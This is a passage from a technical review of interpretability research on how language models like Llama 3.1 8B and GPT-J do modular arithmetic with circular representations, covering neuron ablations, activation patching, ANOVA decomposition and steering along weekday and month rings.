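Kantamneni and Tegmark propose that the models add by combining angles on each circle, as small networks do in the Clock algorithm. In GPT-J, attention heads, mostly in layers 9 to 14, copy the helices for a and b to the last token. Multilayer perceptrons in layers 14 to 18 then produce a helix for a + b, and those in layers 19 to 27 convert it into scores for the possible answers. At some layers, a helix for the sum restored the right answer better than 27 principal components of the last token's activation did.

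*Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition* suggests that circles make addition more tolerant of small errors. A straight line fitted to the numbers in GPT-J explained 99.7% of the variance, but adding numbers by their positions on that line gave the right answer less than 20% of the time for answers below 100, compared with over 80% for GPT-J itself. The model's mistakes also fit a representation that stores the last digit separately. Its wrong answers were too low by exactly 10 in 46% of cases and too high by exactly 10 in 28%.

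Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the perceptrons combine the two helices. The helix for the sum also worked less well in Llama 3.1 8B than in the other models, and they suspected that Llama's perceptrons, which have a different design, allow other methods of addition. Feucht and colleagues studied those perceptrons directly.

### Where the month meets the offset

Feucht and colleagues asked Llama 3.1 8B questions such as "What month is six months after August?" and similar questions about weekdays and 24-hour times. The number to add, or *offset*, went up to two full cycles, such as 24 months. They also gave the model plain sums of numbers from 1 to 100.

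To find where the model combines the month and the offset, they used *distributed alignment search*. This method looks for a small set of dimensions that holds one piece of information, such as the starting month. Suppose one prompt asks for two months after April and another for six months after October. Swapping only the starting month should make the model answer the first prompt with December, two months after October. The new activation is

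h = h₁ + RRᵀ(h₂ − h₁),

where h₁ and h₂ are the activations from the two prompts and the columns of R span the chosen dimensions. Training adjusts R until such swaps produce the expected answers. Feucht and colleagues trained on 3,584 pairs of prompts for each task and tested on 512 others.

At the last token, just before the multilayer perceptron of layer 18, swapping the month worked in 93.4% of test pairs and swapping the offset in 97.5%. Just after the perceptron, the month's success rate was about 80 percentage points lower, and swapping the answer now worked in 85.2% of pairs. For weekdays and hours, the corresponding rates for all three swaps were at least 94%. Plain sums showed a similar change at the same place, although Feucht and colleagues could swap each number separately in only 62% to 64% of pairs.

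The perceptron in layer 18 therefore seems to do much of the addition. If it worked by rotating the month ring, we might expect to find that ring there. Feucht and colleagues fitted circular probes like those of Engels and colleagues and found a ring at the month's own token throughout the model. At the last token, they could not reliably find a ring for the answer until layers 22 to 25. This suggests that the perceptron does not rotate the ring, but the probes used only the first five principal components, so they could have missed a smaller ring at layer 18.

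### August plus six

In the proposed account, the model answers the question in four stages:

1. At the token "August", the activation lies at August's place on the month ring.
2. By layer 18, the last token's activation contains both August, as the number 8, and the offset 6.
3. The perceptron in layer 18 adds them on several circles at once.
4. Later layers convert the sum, 14, to February.

Goodfire's *A Geometric Calculator Inside a Neural Network*, a summary by the interpretability company where several of the researchers work, uses the same example. Each circle stores only the remainder after division by its period:

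| Period | August (8) | Offset (6) | Sum (14) | For comparison: 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 | 2 |
| 10 | 8 | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| 20 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |
| 50 | 8 | 6 | 14 | 2 |

On the circle with period 10, each step is 36 degrees. August (8) is at 288 degrees and the offset (6) is at 216 degrees, which add up to 504 degrees. Subtracting a full turn leaves 144 degrees, the position of 4.

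The circles with periods 2, 5 and 10 determine only the last digit, so they cannot distinguish 14 from 4 or 24, but the circle with period 20 can. The circles with short periods still help to separate neighbouring numbers, as extra frequencies did in the small networks. For example, 13 and 14 are only 7 degrees apart on the circle with period 50 but on opposite sides of the circle with period 2.

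Rotating the month ring would also give February. At 30 degrees per month, August is at 240 degrees, and adding half a turn gives 60 degrees, which is February. To tell the two methods apart, a researcher has to look at the intermediate result. Base-10 addition first produces 14, which has no separate place on the month ring.

### Moving the result into a plain sum

Feucht and colleagues looked for the 14 by patching between tasks. They ran a month question, took the part of the last token's layer-18 activation that held the answer, and inserted it into a plain addition prompt. If that part represented only "February", the model should not answer 14 to the addition prompt.

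In more than 60% of cases, the model gave the predicted sum or that sum plus 100, and it never gave a month. It also gave different numbers for questions with the same answer. For example, one and thirteen months after August are both September, but the sums are 9 and 21. A rotation on a twelve-month ring would end at the same point in both cases, so the different numbers are the strongest evidence in the study that layer 18 does not add on the month ring.

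The numbers that were 100 too high are consistent with the proposed circles. All six periods that Feucht and colleagues found in plain addition (2, 5, 10, 20, 50 and 100) divide 100 exactly, so 14 and 114 have the same position on every circle. Feucht and colleagues suggest that the model does not need to represent hundreds in calendar questions, where the sums are small.

When the model answered a month question incorrectly, such as twenty months after October, the patched activation still gave the right sum in 63% of cases. In those cases, the model had added correctly but failed to convert the sum to a month.

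In the other direction, inserting the result of 6 + 8 into a month question should give February. At layer 18, such patches worked about as often as the unpatched model answers month questions correctly. For weekdays and hours, they worked at least 40% of the time.

The month results are more informative than those for hours or weekdays. Times such as 18:00 already contain number tokens, so it is less surprising that the model adds them as numbers. Weekdays have no fixed numbering. When Feucht and colleagues patched weekday questions into sums, the results were usually 4 too high, as if Monday were 5 instead of 1. In a later experiment, the best fit made Monday 2. They say they do not understand how the model numbers the weekdays.

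### Twenty-eight neurons

In the type of perceptron that Llama uses, each neuron reads the activation h in two ways and multiplies the results:

output = SiLU(g·h) × (u·h) × d.

The vectors g, u and d are learned in training. SiLU leaves large positive numbers almost unchanged and brings large negative ones close to zero. The neuron multiplies its two readings, scales d by the product, and adds the result to the residual stream. These neurons can therefore directly do the multiplication needed to combine angles.

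To find the relevant neurons in layer 18, Feucht and colleagues measured how much of each neuron's d lay in the dimensions that held the answer. They chose a cutoff by eye, which left 28 neurons for plain addition, or 0.2% of the layer. The same cutoff gave 16 neurons for months, 15 for weekdays and 26 for hours. All of these were among the 28, except for one hours neuron.

They then ran three tests. In the first, they set these 28 neurons to zero. In the second, they set all the other neurons in layer 18 to zero. In the third, they reversed the sign of the 28 neurons' activations. The calendar rows in the table cover offsets of up to one cycle, and all figures are percentages of correct answers.

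| Task | Unchanged | Only the 28 kept | The 28 removed | Sign reversed | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Months | 81.3 | 77.8 | 36.8 | 14.6 | 8.3 |
| Weekdays | 91.8 | 89.8 | 40.8 | 20.4 | 14.3 |
| Hours | 93.1 | 80.6 | 50.7 | 16.3 | 4.2 |
| Plain sums | 94.6 | 86.4 | 24.1 | 3.0 | 0.5 |

Removing the other 99.8% of neurons in the layer did much less harm than removing these 28. This is strong evidence that all four tasks rely on the same small part of layer 18. But the rest of the network was intact in each test, so the 28 neurons are not enough to do the arithmetic alone.

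The neurons fall into groups by period. For example, the six neurons with period 5 respond in a pattern that repeats whenever the sum increases by 5, and each pushes the activation in its own direction in the plane of the period-5 circle. Together, the pushes point roughly to the correct remainder. At least in the hours task, 17 of the 28 neurons have one reading that depends mainly on the starting value and another that depends mainly on the offset. One such neuron's first reading is high for hours divisible by 5, and its second is high for offsets of 1, 6, 11 and so on. In plain addition, both readings of every neuron depend on both numbers.

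Two neurons distinguish odd sums from even ones. When Feucht and colleagues removed only those two, the model gave more probability to neighbouring answers of the wrong parity, such as January or March when the correct answer was February.

Researchers disagree about whether language models do arithmetic with one coherent algorithm or with collections of neurons that follow simple rules. *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?* (2026) describes research that takes the second view, and examines whether the same neurons serve symbolic sums, word problems and code. The neuron groups above may fit both views, because a neuron that responds to even sums follows a simple rule, while the position on a circle comes from several neurons together.

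### What the neurons leave unexplained

The 28 neurons do not fully account for the size of the sum. When Feucht and colleagues plotted their outputs for four hours after 18:00, the groups with periods 2, 5, 10 and 20 pointed to 22, but those with periods 50 and 100 contributed almost nothing. The first four groups cannot distinguish 22 from 2, because both leave the same remainder when divided by 2, 5, 10 or 20, so something else must make the model answer 22:00 instead of 02:00. Feucht and colleagues also think their cutoff excluded some neurons with long periods, because keeping only the 28 mainly harmed plain sums of two large numbers.

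To test the circles themselves, Feucht and colleagues trained linear probes on plain sums to read the sine and cosine for each period, then used the probes to change the sum in calendar questions. For a period T with readings s and c, the distance from the centre is r = √(s² + c²). For a new sum n, they set the readings to αr sin(2πn/T) and αr cos(2πn/T), where α scales the radius. For example, "four months after March" has the sum 7, and changing it to 6 should give June instead of July.

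On average, the answers followed the new sum in all three calendar tasks, even though the probes were trained only on plain addition. But this required enlarging the circles to ten times their natural size (α = 10). Steering also worked much better for some prompts than for others, and largely failed on the prompt about three months after January. Goodfire presents steering as proof that the model uses these circles, but concedes in a footnote that the enlargement makes the story "compelling, but incomplete".

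In *Algorithms in a real LLM*, Yudin (2026) independently found the same six periods at layer 18 and also changed calendar answers with probes trained on plain sums. Steering worked better at α = 5 than at the original setting of 10. On month questions, the model gave the intended answer 79% of the time at α = 5, compared with 66% at α = 10.

Yudin also tested whether the model depends on the twelve probe directions, a sine and a cosine for each period. Removing them at layer 18 lowered accuracy only from 66% to 62% on months and from 69% to 67% on weekdays. New probes still found similar waves in the remaining activations. In another test, with probes trained separately for each layer, removing twelve directions at layer 18, 19 or 20 alone reduced weekday accuracy to about 25%. Yudin does not explain why the two results for layer 18 differ so much, so neither reliably measures how much the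 model depends on these directions.

When Yudin removed the directions from eight layers at once, accuracy on months fell from 83% to 44%, still far above chance. The model therefore seems to have several copies of the information, or other ways to do the sums. Feucht and colleagues do not establish how later layers turn 14 into February.

### What the month ring does

Engels and colleagues had already shown that moving a month to a new place on its ring changes the answer. This is compatible with base-10 addition because they changed the activation at the month's own token, before the model copied the month to the last token. Suppose they move August to May's place in the question about six months after August. Rotating the ring half a turn from May gives November, and so does converting May to 5 and adding 6 to get 11. The two methods agree for every month and offset, so the experiment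 doesn't show which one the model uses.

It does show that the ring identifies the input, because the model takes its starting month from the position on the ring. To compute the sum on the ring, later layers would have to rotate that position by an angle that depends on the offset. The different results for one and thirteen months after August are good evidence that layer 18 of Llama 3.1 does not do this.

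If the model gets a month's number from the month ring, it needs a nonlinear step, which might treat the twelve positions as twelve labels. January and November are 1 and 11, so they share a position on the circle with period 10 but have different positions on the month ring. A linear map could bring those two points together only by flattening the whole ring onto a line. Engels and colleagues averaged out everything outside the ring's plane and still changed the answers, so the models they tested do not depend on any separate copy of the number 8 that the activation at "August" might contain.

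Those models were Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, not Llama 3.1. The prompts also differed. Engels and colleagues had the models complete statements, while Feucht and colleagues asked questions. Over the same offsets, Llama 3.1 did worse than Llama 3 on months (about 118 of 144 correct, compared with 143) but better on weekdays (about 45 of 49, compared with 29). Wording alone can also change accuracy substantially. Llama 3.1's accuracy fell to 19% when Feucht and colleagues asked in which month a pregnant woman would give birth.

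The difference matters for Feucht and colleagues' argument that a rotation should work equally well anywhere on a ring, which has no end. Llama 3.1 was always right when the answer fell within the same year, but for offsets of up to twelve months it correctly answered only about two-thirds of the questions that passed December. Llama 3 made only one mistake on the 78 prompts that passed December, so this argument does not apply to it.

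Base-10 addition is therefore well supported for months in Llama 3.1 8B. It is also compatible with the earlier experiments in Llama 3 and Mistral, but remains untested in those models. Feucht and colleagues caution that the mechanism may not generalise beyond the one model they studied. Yudin found signs of only a partial version in Qwen 2.5 7B, where the probes worked well only for periods of 2 and 100. Feucht and colleagues also tested only forward steps, not questions such as which month comes four months before July.

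A more direct test would combine the two experiments in one model. A researcher could move August to May's place on the ring at the month's token, let the model run to layer 18, and patch the result into a plain addition prompt. If the month ring supplies the number for base-10 addition, the model should answer 11.

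## Relations among three months: structure the model uses and structure it ignores

The calendar questions in the earlier experiments all stated how many months to add. *Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gave Llama 3.1 8B a puzzle in which the model must work out that number itself. In one prompt, a conference runs from January 13 to March 13, which is "the same time as between May 13 and", and the model should continue with "July".

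Call the three months A, B and C. The interval from A to B is B − A = 2 months, and the answer is D = C + B − A, counted modulo 12. The prompt also contains the intervals from B to C and from C to A. Arora and colleagues found all three intervals neatly arranged in the activations, but only the one from A to B had much effect on the answer.

Arora and colleagues ran all 1,728 combinations of A, B and C in ten versions with different names, events and dates, and recorded the last token's activation after every layer. When the three months were all different, the model's first choice was right 62.2% of the time. The right month was among its top three choices 85.4% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing among the twelve months. They mostly report the top-three figure because it varies less with the length of the interval.

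### Splitting an activation into parts

The last token's activation depends on each month separately and also on how the months combine. Arora and colleagues separated these effects with a statistical method called the functional ANOVA decomposition. If φ(A, B, C) is the activation for one prompt, then

φ(A, B, C) = μ + h(A) + h(B) + h(C) + h(A, B) + h(B, C) + h(C, A) + h(A, B, C).

Every term comes from averages over prompts:

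- μ is the average over all prompts.
- h(A) is the average over all prompts with the same A, minus μ.
- h(A, B) is the average over all prompts with the same A and B, minus μ, h(A) and h(B).
- h(A, B, C) is whatever remains after subtracting all the other terms.

For a small example, suppose the year had only three months, so that January followed March. Leave out C, and let each activation be a single number:

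| | B = January | B = February | B = March | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A = January | 12 | 6 | 3 | 7 |
| A = February | 8 | 14 | 8 | 10 |
| A = March | 13 | 10 | 16 | 13 |
| Average | 11 | 10 | 9 | 10 |

The mean μ is 10. For January to February, h(A) is 7 − 10 = −3 and h(B) is 10 − 10 = 0, so h(A, B) = 6 − 10 + 3 − 0 = −1. February to March gives 8 − 10 − 0 + 1 = −1, and March to January gives 13 − 10 − 3 − 1 = −1. The activations for these pairs, 6, 8 and 13, have no common pattern, but all three pairs have the same pairwise term because the months in each pair are one month apart.

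Engels and colleagues had used the same kind of subtraction, with two variables, to find their ring for the answer.

The decomposition also determines which term each quantity appears in. If you know A but not B, every interval from A to B is equally likely, so any difference in average activation between two intervals can only come from the A–B term. Similarly, knowing any two of the three months leaves all twelve answers equally likely, so any difference in average activation between two answers can only come from the three-way term.

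### Measuring how tidy a term is

The *mode fraction* measures how far a term depends only on the relevant interval or answer. For the A–B term, take the average of h(A, B) over all pairs with the same interval γ, and call it h̄(γ). The mode fraction is then

m = (average of |h̄(γ)|² over intervals) / (average of |h(A, B)|² over pairs).

It is 1 in the three-month example, where the interval completely determines the pairwise term. Arora and colleagues calculate it from Fourier modes and prove that the two definitions agree. For the three-way term, they group the prompts by the answer D instead of by the interval.

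Random vectors would score about 0.09 for a pairwise term and 0.008 for the three-way term. In each dimension, the A–B term has 144 values that must average zero for each A and each B, so only 11 × 11 = 121 of them are free to vary. A pattern that depends only on the interval has 11 free values, and 11/121 is about 0.09. For the three-way term, the ratio is 11/1,331, or about 0.008.

A term can have a high mode fraction even when its vectors are tiny, so Arora and colleagues also report the *energy fraction*, the term's share of the total variation around μ. In their main analysis, they leave out prompts that repeat a month because these produce unusually long vectors that would inflate the scores.

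### Four tidy terms

In the middle layers, all three pairwise terms have high mode fractions. The three-way term has almost no order until around layers 17 to 18, when it quickly becomes organised by the answer. The three-way term's energy fraction rises sharply at the same depth, while the A–B term's energy fraction falls from its peak at layer 15.

Arora and colleagues tested which terms the model uses by subtracting one term at a time from the last token's activation at one layer and letting the remaining layers run.

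| Term | What organises it | Effect of removing it on top-three accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A–B | Interval from A to B | Large drop, mainly in layers 15 to 17 |
| B–C | Interval from B to C | Very little |
| C–A | Interval from C to A | Very little |
| Three-way | Answer, from about layer 18 | Large drop after layer 17 |

The C–A result is the most striking because the model could have solved the puzzle with that interval. May is four months after January, and four months after March is also July. This information is present in an orderly form, but the model does not seem to use it.

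Part of the contrast may come from the lengths of the vectors. Arora and colleagues list these lengths at layer 15 for one version of the prompt. For pairs of different months, the A–B vectors average about 3.3 in length, compared with 1.7 for C–A and 1.2 for B–C. Removing a shorter vector disturbs the activation less, whatever it represents. Subtracting random vectors of the same length as each term would help to separate the effect of length from the effect of what the term represents.

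A second experiment makes size a less likely explanation. Arora and colleagues replaced the last token's activation with μ plus a single term. Keeping only the A–B term preserved the model's accuracy until about layer 17. Later layers can still copy C from its own token. They could also copy B, which is all they would need to get the answer from the C–A interval. But keeping only the C–A term or only the B–C term worked about as badly as keeping only μ.

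The A–B term stays well organised to the end of the network, although removing it does most of its harm in layers 15 to 17. A plot from a late layer could therefore show a clear pattern of intervals that the model no longer uses.

### From the interval to the answer

The A–B term matters before the three-way term does, which suggests that the model uses the A–B term to build the three-way term. Arora and colleagues tested this by removing the A–B term at layer 15 and recalculating the decomposition in every later layer. The three-way term no longer became organised at layer 18. It regained some order in later layers, but its energy fraction stayed well below normal. This is good evidence that the model first finds the interval, then uses it to find the answer.

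They looked only at the last token, so they can't tell whether the model calculates the interval there or calculates it at B's token and then copies it to the last token.

From about layer 18, keeping only μ and the three-way term raised accuracy above the unmodified model's. Arora and colleagues show this in plots but do not state the size of the gain. They suggest that the three pairwise terms may interfere with computation in the last few layers. But this replacement also removes the three single-month terms, so the interference could equally come from those. For example, h(C) might make the model more likely to repeat the month it has just read. This is impractical as a way to improve the model because calculating the three-way term requires knowing the three months and running all 1,728 prompts.

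### Changing the interval

Removing a term shows that the model needs something in it, which may not be the interval. Arora and colleagues therefore tried to steer the model from one interval to another. To lengthen the interval γ by δ months, they changed the activation to

φ + α(h̄(γ + δ) − h̄(γ)),

with α = 1. If δ = 4, the interval from January to March changes from two months to six, and the answer should change from July to November. This worked best in layers 15 to 17. From layer 18 onwards, the corresponding change to the average for the answer worked better.

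Feucht and colleagues had to enlarge their circles tenfold to steer the same model, while these vectors worked without enlargement. The two methods are not directly comparable, because they changed only a sine and a cosine for each period, whereas these vectors are differences between averages and include everything that varies with the interval. As with the weekday swaps, a model that treated the intervals as separate labels would respond the same way, so the experiment does not show that the model uses their arrangement around a ring.

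The interval also transferred between subjects. Arora and colleagues wrote a version of the puzzle about hours, such as from 3 o'clock to 5 o'clock, and moved its A–B term into the month puzzle. This restored much of the accuracy the model had lost when they removed the original term. They could also steer the months with vectors calculated partly from the hours. However, moving the months' term into the hour puzzle left the model less accurate than it was without any change.

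The three-way term transferred less reliably until they rotated it to match the other subject's dimensions. We might expect this difference because an interval of two is the same for months and hours, while the answers "July" and "7" are different words.

These results fit the finding that Llama 3.1 8B uses the same neurons at layer 18 to add months, hours and plain numbers. They do not show whether the model adds in base 10, because Arora and colleagues group sums of 2 and 14 under the same answer, February.

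### Order without a task

Control prompts help to explain why intervals the model doesn't use are still so ordered. One prompt mentioned A and B but asked only for the month after C. Another listed three talks and asked for the month of the second. Neither question requires an interval, yet the pairwise terms could still have high mode fractions, with small energy fractions. Arora and colleagues suggest that months appearing together can be enough to produce this order, which is consistent with Karkada and colleagues' account of text statistics.

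The three-way term stayed close to zero on both measures in these prompts, and also in prompts that kept the original wording but replaced the months with fruits, which have no calendar order. Of the four terms, only the three-way one appears to depend on the task.

The main pattern held in seven models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Mistral families, with 3 to 24 billion parameters. Arora and colleagues tested weekdays and musical notes as well as months, and they also tested hours in the two Llama models. Removing the A–B term always caused harm at an earlier layer than removing the three-way term, and removing either of the other pairwise terms had little or no effect. In the Gemma models, the change from one term to the other took several layers. The wording of the puzzle differed between models, partly because each model had to be able to answer it.

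The decomposition needs twelve times as many prompts for each month added to the puzzle, so a fourth month would raise the number from 1,728 to 20,736. It also requires variables that can be changed independently, which is rarely possible in ordinary text.

### Choosing the layer and the token

Haim and McNamee (2026), in *Emergent Causal–Geometric Dynamics Across Depth in Large Language Models*, studied how the effect of an intervention depends on depth. They gave Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen 2.5 7B the kind of month question that states the offset, and made two changes in separate runs:

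- At the starting month's token, they added the difference between the average activations for two months.
- At the last token, they added the difference between the average activations for two answers.

The experiment measured how far each change moved the model's preference from the old answer to the new one. Changes at the month token worked in roughly the first two-thirds of the layers, and changes at the last token worked in roughly the last third. Changes at the offset token showed the same early pattern as those at the month token, and weekday and clock questions produced the same division.

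The last token can still matter before the final third of the layers. Haim and McNamee changed only the answer there, while Arora and colleagues changed the interval at layers 15 to 17 of 32 and did affect the output. An experiment in the middle layers can fail because it targets a quantity the model has not calculated yet.

Haim and McNamee also tested an activation's direction and length separately. In the late layers, changing only the direction of the last token's activation changed the answer, but changing only its length had almost no effect. This is likely because a longer activation scales all the output scores together, which makes the model more confident but keeps the scores in the same order. Changing only the direction at the month's token had little effect in any layer. This is harder to explain, since Engels and colleagues changed answers by replacing nearly the whole activation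 at that token.

Mamidanna, Rai and colleagues (2025) timed this more precisely in *All for One* by restricting when tokens in Llama 3 8B could exchange information. For sums of three numbers, they replaced each token's activation after the first 15 layers with its average over prompts that had the same token in that position. This removed any information about the other numbers from the activation. They then let the last token read from the others in only two layers, numbered 15 and 16. The restricted model still correctly answered 99.5% of the sums that the full model got right. But under the same restrictions it solved almost no simple word problems or Python code problems, so this timing does not hold for every task, even in the same model.

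The right place to plot and test a ring for the month is therefore the month's own token, in the layers before the model copies the information elsewhere. At the last token, the same layers may show the month, the interval or nothing useful. Haim and McNamee stress that orderly structure exists at every depth, so a neat plot doesn't show which layer to test. The causal test has to cover many layers, because removing the A–B term only at layer 5 or layer 25 could wrongly suggest that the model never needs it.

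*Linear Probes to Bayesian Manifolds* (Kumar, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) suggests that this problem is common. The paper studied two-digit addition and multiplication in three models, always at the last token, and tested the shapes it found for quantities such as carries and final digits. Removing a shape's dimensions clearly affected the correct answer's score in only about 42% of the 1,330 cases with a supported shape. It made almost no difference whether the shape belonged to the quantity itself or came from a related one.

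Some of these failures are probably due to the choice of layer. At layer 4, even removing all the dimensions found by the probe changed average accuracy by less than two percentage points. In five of the six combinations of model and task, the largest effect was at the middle layer. The threshold for a clear effect is also somewhat arbitrary, and a shape could affect outputs that Kumar and colleagues did not measure.

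As with plots, a researcher who searches many layers should confirm the result on prompts that did not guide the choice. They also have to repeat the search for each model. In Pythia and GPT-J, Mamidanna and colleagues had to let the last token read from the other tokens for seven or eight layers instead of two, starting at layer 9. Even then, the restricted models correctly answered only about 63% of the two-number sums that the full models got right.

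## Steering around the weekday ring: one continuous loop or seven separate states

Most causal tests of the weekday ring move an activation from one day's place to another's, so they can't show whether the points between days mean anything. Two papers tested those points and reached different conclusions. Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, moved activations gradually around a ring in Llama 3.1 8B, and the model's answer changed gradually too. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, Not a Ring*, moved activations around a ring in a much earlier layer of the same model, and the output changed in seven steps.

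Wurgaft and colleagues posted their paper as a preprint in May, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it on its 2026 website. Gupta and colleagues posted theirs, also a preprint, in October, and there appears to be no published reply to it yet. They thank Joshua Engels, the first author of the original weekday study, and Thomas Fel, a co-author of the May paper, for comments on a draft.

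### One curve for activations, another for answers

Wurgaft and colleagues asked a model 49 questions such as "What day is two days after Monday?" and recorded the last token's activation after layer 28 of 32. They grouped the activations by correct answer, so their ring represents the answer day, whereas the original circular intervention changed the starting day at that day's token.

The researchers reduced the activations to 64 principal components and averaged them for each answer to get seven centroids. They then drew a closed *spline*, a smooth curve made of cubic pieces, that passes exactly through the centroids. Every position on the curve has a coordinate, so a researcher can pick, for example, the point a third of the way from Monday to Tuesday. The interpolation formula determines every point between the centroids, which are the only points on the curve computed directly from the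 model's activations.

They drew a second curve through the model's outputs. For each question, they recorded the probability of each weekday and put all the remaining probability into an eighth class, "other". These eight numbers define a point in what they call *behaviour space*. To measure how far apart two outputs p and q are, they used the *Hellinger distance*:

d(p, q) = |√p − √q| / √2,

where √p takes the square root of each probability. The distance is 0 for identical outputs and 1 for outputs that have no possible answer in common.

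Suppose the model always gives the right day a probability of 95% and each of its two neighbours 2.5%. The Hellinger distance from the output for Monday is then 0.83 to the output for Tuesday, 0.99 to Wednesday's and 1 to Thursday's. Neighbouring days are closest because the output for each gives some probability to the other. In Llama, the average outputs formed a ring in calendar order, which Wurgaft and colleagues describe as a new discovery.

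They repeated the analysis with months, letters of the alphabet and people's ages. The months formed rings in both activation space and behaviour space, while the letters and ages formed open curves. Distances along the activation curve correlated with distances along the behaviour curve at 0.99 for weekdays, 0.89 for months and 0.999 for both letters and ages. With straight-line distances between activations instead, the correlations fell to 0.89 for weekdays, 0.53 for months, 0.71 for letters and 0.36 for ages.

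The high correlations are not very surprising, because both curves pass through the values in the same order. Both distances therefore grow with the number of values in between, and the correlation will be high unless the spacing is very uneven. Straight-line distances correlate less well partly because they level off, while the length of a path keeps growing. Experiments that change the activations give stronger evidence.

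### Around the ring or straight across

Wurgaft and colleagues compared two ways of moving an activation from one answer to another, such as from Monday to Thursday. *Manifold steering* follows the spline, while *linear steering* goes straight from one centroid to the other. For each pair of answers, they placed 50 points along each path, inserted them one at a time into the model's activations for 16 questions, and ran the last layers to compute the output.

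Along the spline, the probability moved from Monday to Tuesday, then to Wednesday and Thursday. Along the straight line, it tended to jump between non-adjacent days, an effect the researchers call "teleportation". Near the middle of the line, unrelated tokens sometimes became more probable than any single day. Goodfire's *Steering Along Manifolds to Control Neural Networks*, a summary for general readers, includes a demonstration.

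The paths were compared by measuring how far each output was from the nearest point on the behaviour curve. A score of zero would mean that every steered output was on the curve.

| Task | Along the spline | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

Another difference is that manifold steering replaced only the activation's 64 principal components, while linear steering replaced the whole activation. This should matter little for weekdays, because 49 activations can vary in at most 48 dimensions, fewer than the 64 components. It could matter more for ages, which had 909 prompts. Part of the spline's advantage there may come from leaving more of the original activation in place.

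Wurgaft and colleagues also ran the experiment in reverse. They chose a series of outputs along the behaviour curve and searched for activations that would produce them, starting from a straight line. The search bent the line towards the spline. On a scale where 1 means the path lies exactly on the spline, the resulting path for weekdays scored 0.77, compared with 0.42 for a straight line. Months and letters gave similar results, but ages reached only 0.47.

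### Curves and surfaces learned from a prompt

Text statistics may explain why a model arranges weekdays in a ring, but they can't explain an arrangement that exists only in the prompt. Wurgaft and colleagues therefore assigned everyday nouns such as "film" and "rain" to the squares of a 5 × 5 grid. They wrote each prompt by moving at random between neighbouring squares and listing the word on each, for up to 2,048 words. After enough words, Llama predicts that the next one will come from a neighbouring square, although the words have no such relation in ordinary text.

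The shape fitted to the activations was a curved surface, since a grid has two dimensions. Distances along this surface correlated at 0.99 with distances along the matching surface in behaviour space, compared with 0.90 for straight-line distances. For a 9 × 9 grid rolled into a cylinder, the correlations were 0.99 and 0.81. Moving along one coordinate of the surface changed the predicted column and had little effect on the row. This is good evidence that a model can form such a shape while it reads, and that steering along it gives orderly control over the output.

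An experiment with a small video model is less informative. The model predicted the next image of a car in a valley. The researchers calculated its "output", a set of probabilities for the car's position, from the distances between activations, so a close match between activations and outputs was partly guaranteed by the method.

A small replication posted on an online forum found a weekday ring at layer 20 of Gemma 2 2B and another in the model's outputs, but it did not test steering.

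### An earlier sign of continuity

Engels and colleagues had already looked for activations between the days. In their first plots, the days formed the corners of a heptagon, with no points between them. They then gave Mistral 7B phrases such as "very early on Monday" and "very late on Monday", and projected the layer 30 activations onto the plane of the ring. The "very early" points were shifted slightly towards the previous day, and the "very late" points slightly towards the next. Phrases with "morning" and "evening" gave similar results.

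They concluded that the ring represents time as continuous. If so, the gap between Monday and Tuesday would represent the hours around midnight. But they only plotted the shifts, without comparing them to shifts caused by words unrelated to time or testing whether the model used them.

### Steps when steering starts early

Gupta and colleagues drew the same kind of spline but steered at the weekday's own token, after layer 2. They used 20 sentence templates, such as "On Monday, she missed her train." If a is the original activation, c the centroid of the day in the sentence and σ(u) the chosen point on the spline, the new activation is

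x = a + σ(u) − c.

Steering a Monday sentence to Tuesday's position on the spline adds the difference between the Tuesday and Monday centroids to its activation. Setting the position u between two neighboring days moves the activation into the gap between their centroids. In both cases, the activation keeps whatever distinguished the sentence from the average Monday sentence.

Gupta and colleagues avoided calendar questions in the main experiment because these push the model to answer with the name of a day, which could make any representation look discrete. The seven day names receive about 74% of the probability at the point where the model answers a calendar question, compared with about 2% at the full stop of the ordinary sentences, where the researchers measured the output.

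As the activation moved around the ring at constant speed, the output changed slowly near each day and quickly in between. On the calendar questions, the researchers saw the same pattern when they steered at the starting day's token after layer 2, but the output changed smoothly when they steered at the answer position after layer 28.

That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth, because the two experiments also changed different tokens and different quantities (the starting day in one and the answer in the other). In a further measurement, Gupta and colleagues steered only at layer 2 and recorded the response in every layer from 3 to 31. The contrast between days and gaps grew from layer to layer, so the network builds up the steps gradually instead of creating them all in its final output.

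The steps show that later layers respond to the ring roughly as if it held seven categories, but layer 2 itself could hold more than seven values. A model could represent the exact time in an early layer and need only the name of the day to continue a sentence about a missed train. To rule this out, researchers have to look for information about time in the gaps.

### Why the last layers give smooth answers

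Gupta and colleagues argue that the smooth steering at layer 28 is weak evidence of a continuous representation, because an activation so close to the output maps almost directly to the scores for the next token.

In a simplified model, no layers follow the ring, which has a radius of 1. Each day's score is 10 times the activation's coordinate in that day's direction, and all other tokens together count as one token with a fixed score of 5. A token with score s has a probability proportional to eˢ.

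| Position of the activation | Monday | Tuesday | Other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday's place | 95% | 2% | 0.6% |
| On the ring, halfway from Monday to Tuesday | 49.5% | 49.5% | 0.9% |
| On the straight line, halfway from Monday to Thursday | 1% | 4% | 89% |

This model only compares an activation with seven labels and doesn't represent any time between Monday and Tuesday. Yet moving the activation around the ring shifts probability smoothly from one day to the next, while moving it along the straight path leads to a region where unrelated tokens are most probable. These are two of the main effects that Wurgaft and colleagues observed, so neither can be used to distinguish a continuous ring from seven labels.

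Manifold steering is no less useful if this argument is right. For moving between answers without producing nonsense on the way, following the ring works better than cutting across it, whatever the gaps represent. Wurgaft and colleagues chose a late layer so that the model would already have computed the answer. They also acknowledge that all their experiments manipulate outputs directly, and that steering the intermediate quantities in a calculation is still to be done.

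Bhalla and colleagues also moved activations smoothly between weekday centroids and concluded that the ring's shape influences the model's behaviour. A model that represents the weekdays as seven separate states could also pass this test.

### Seven minima in sensitivity

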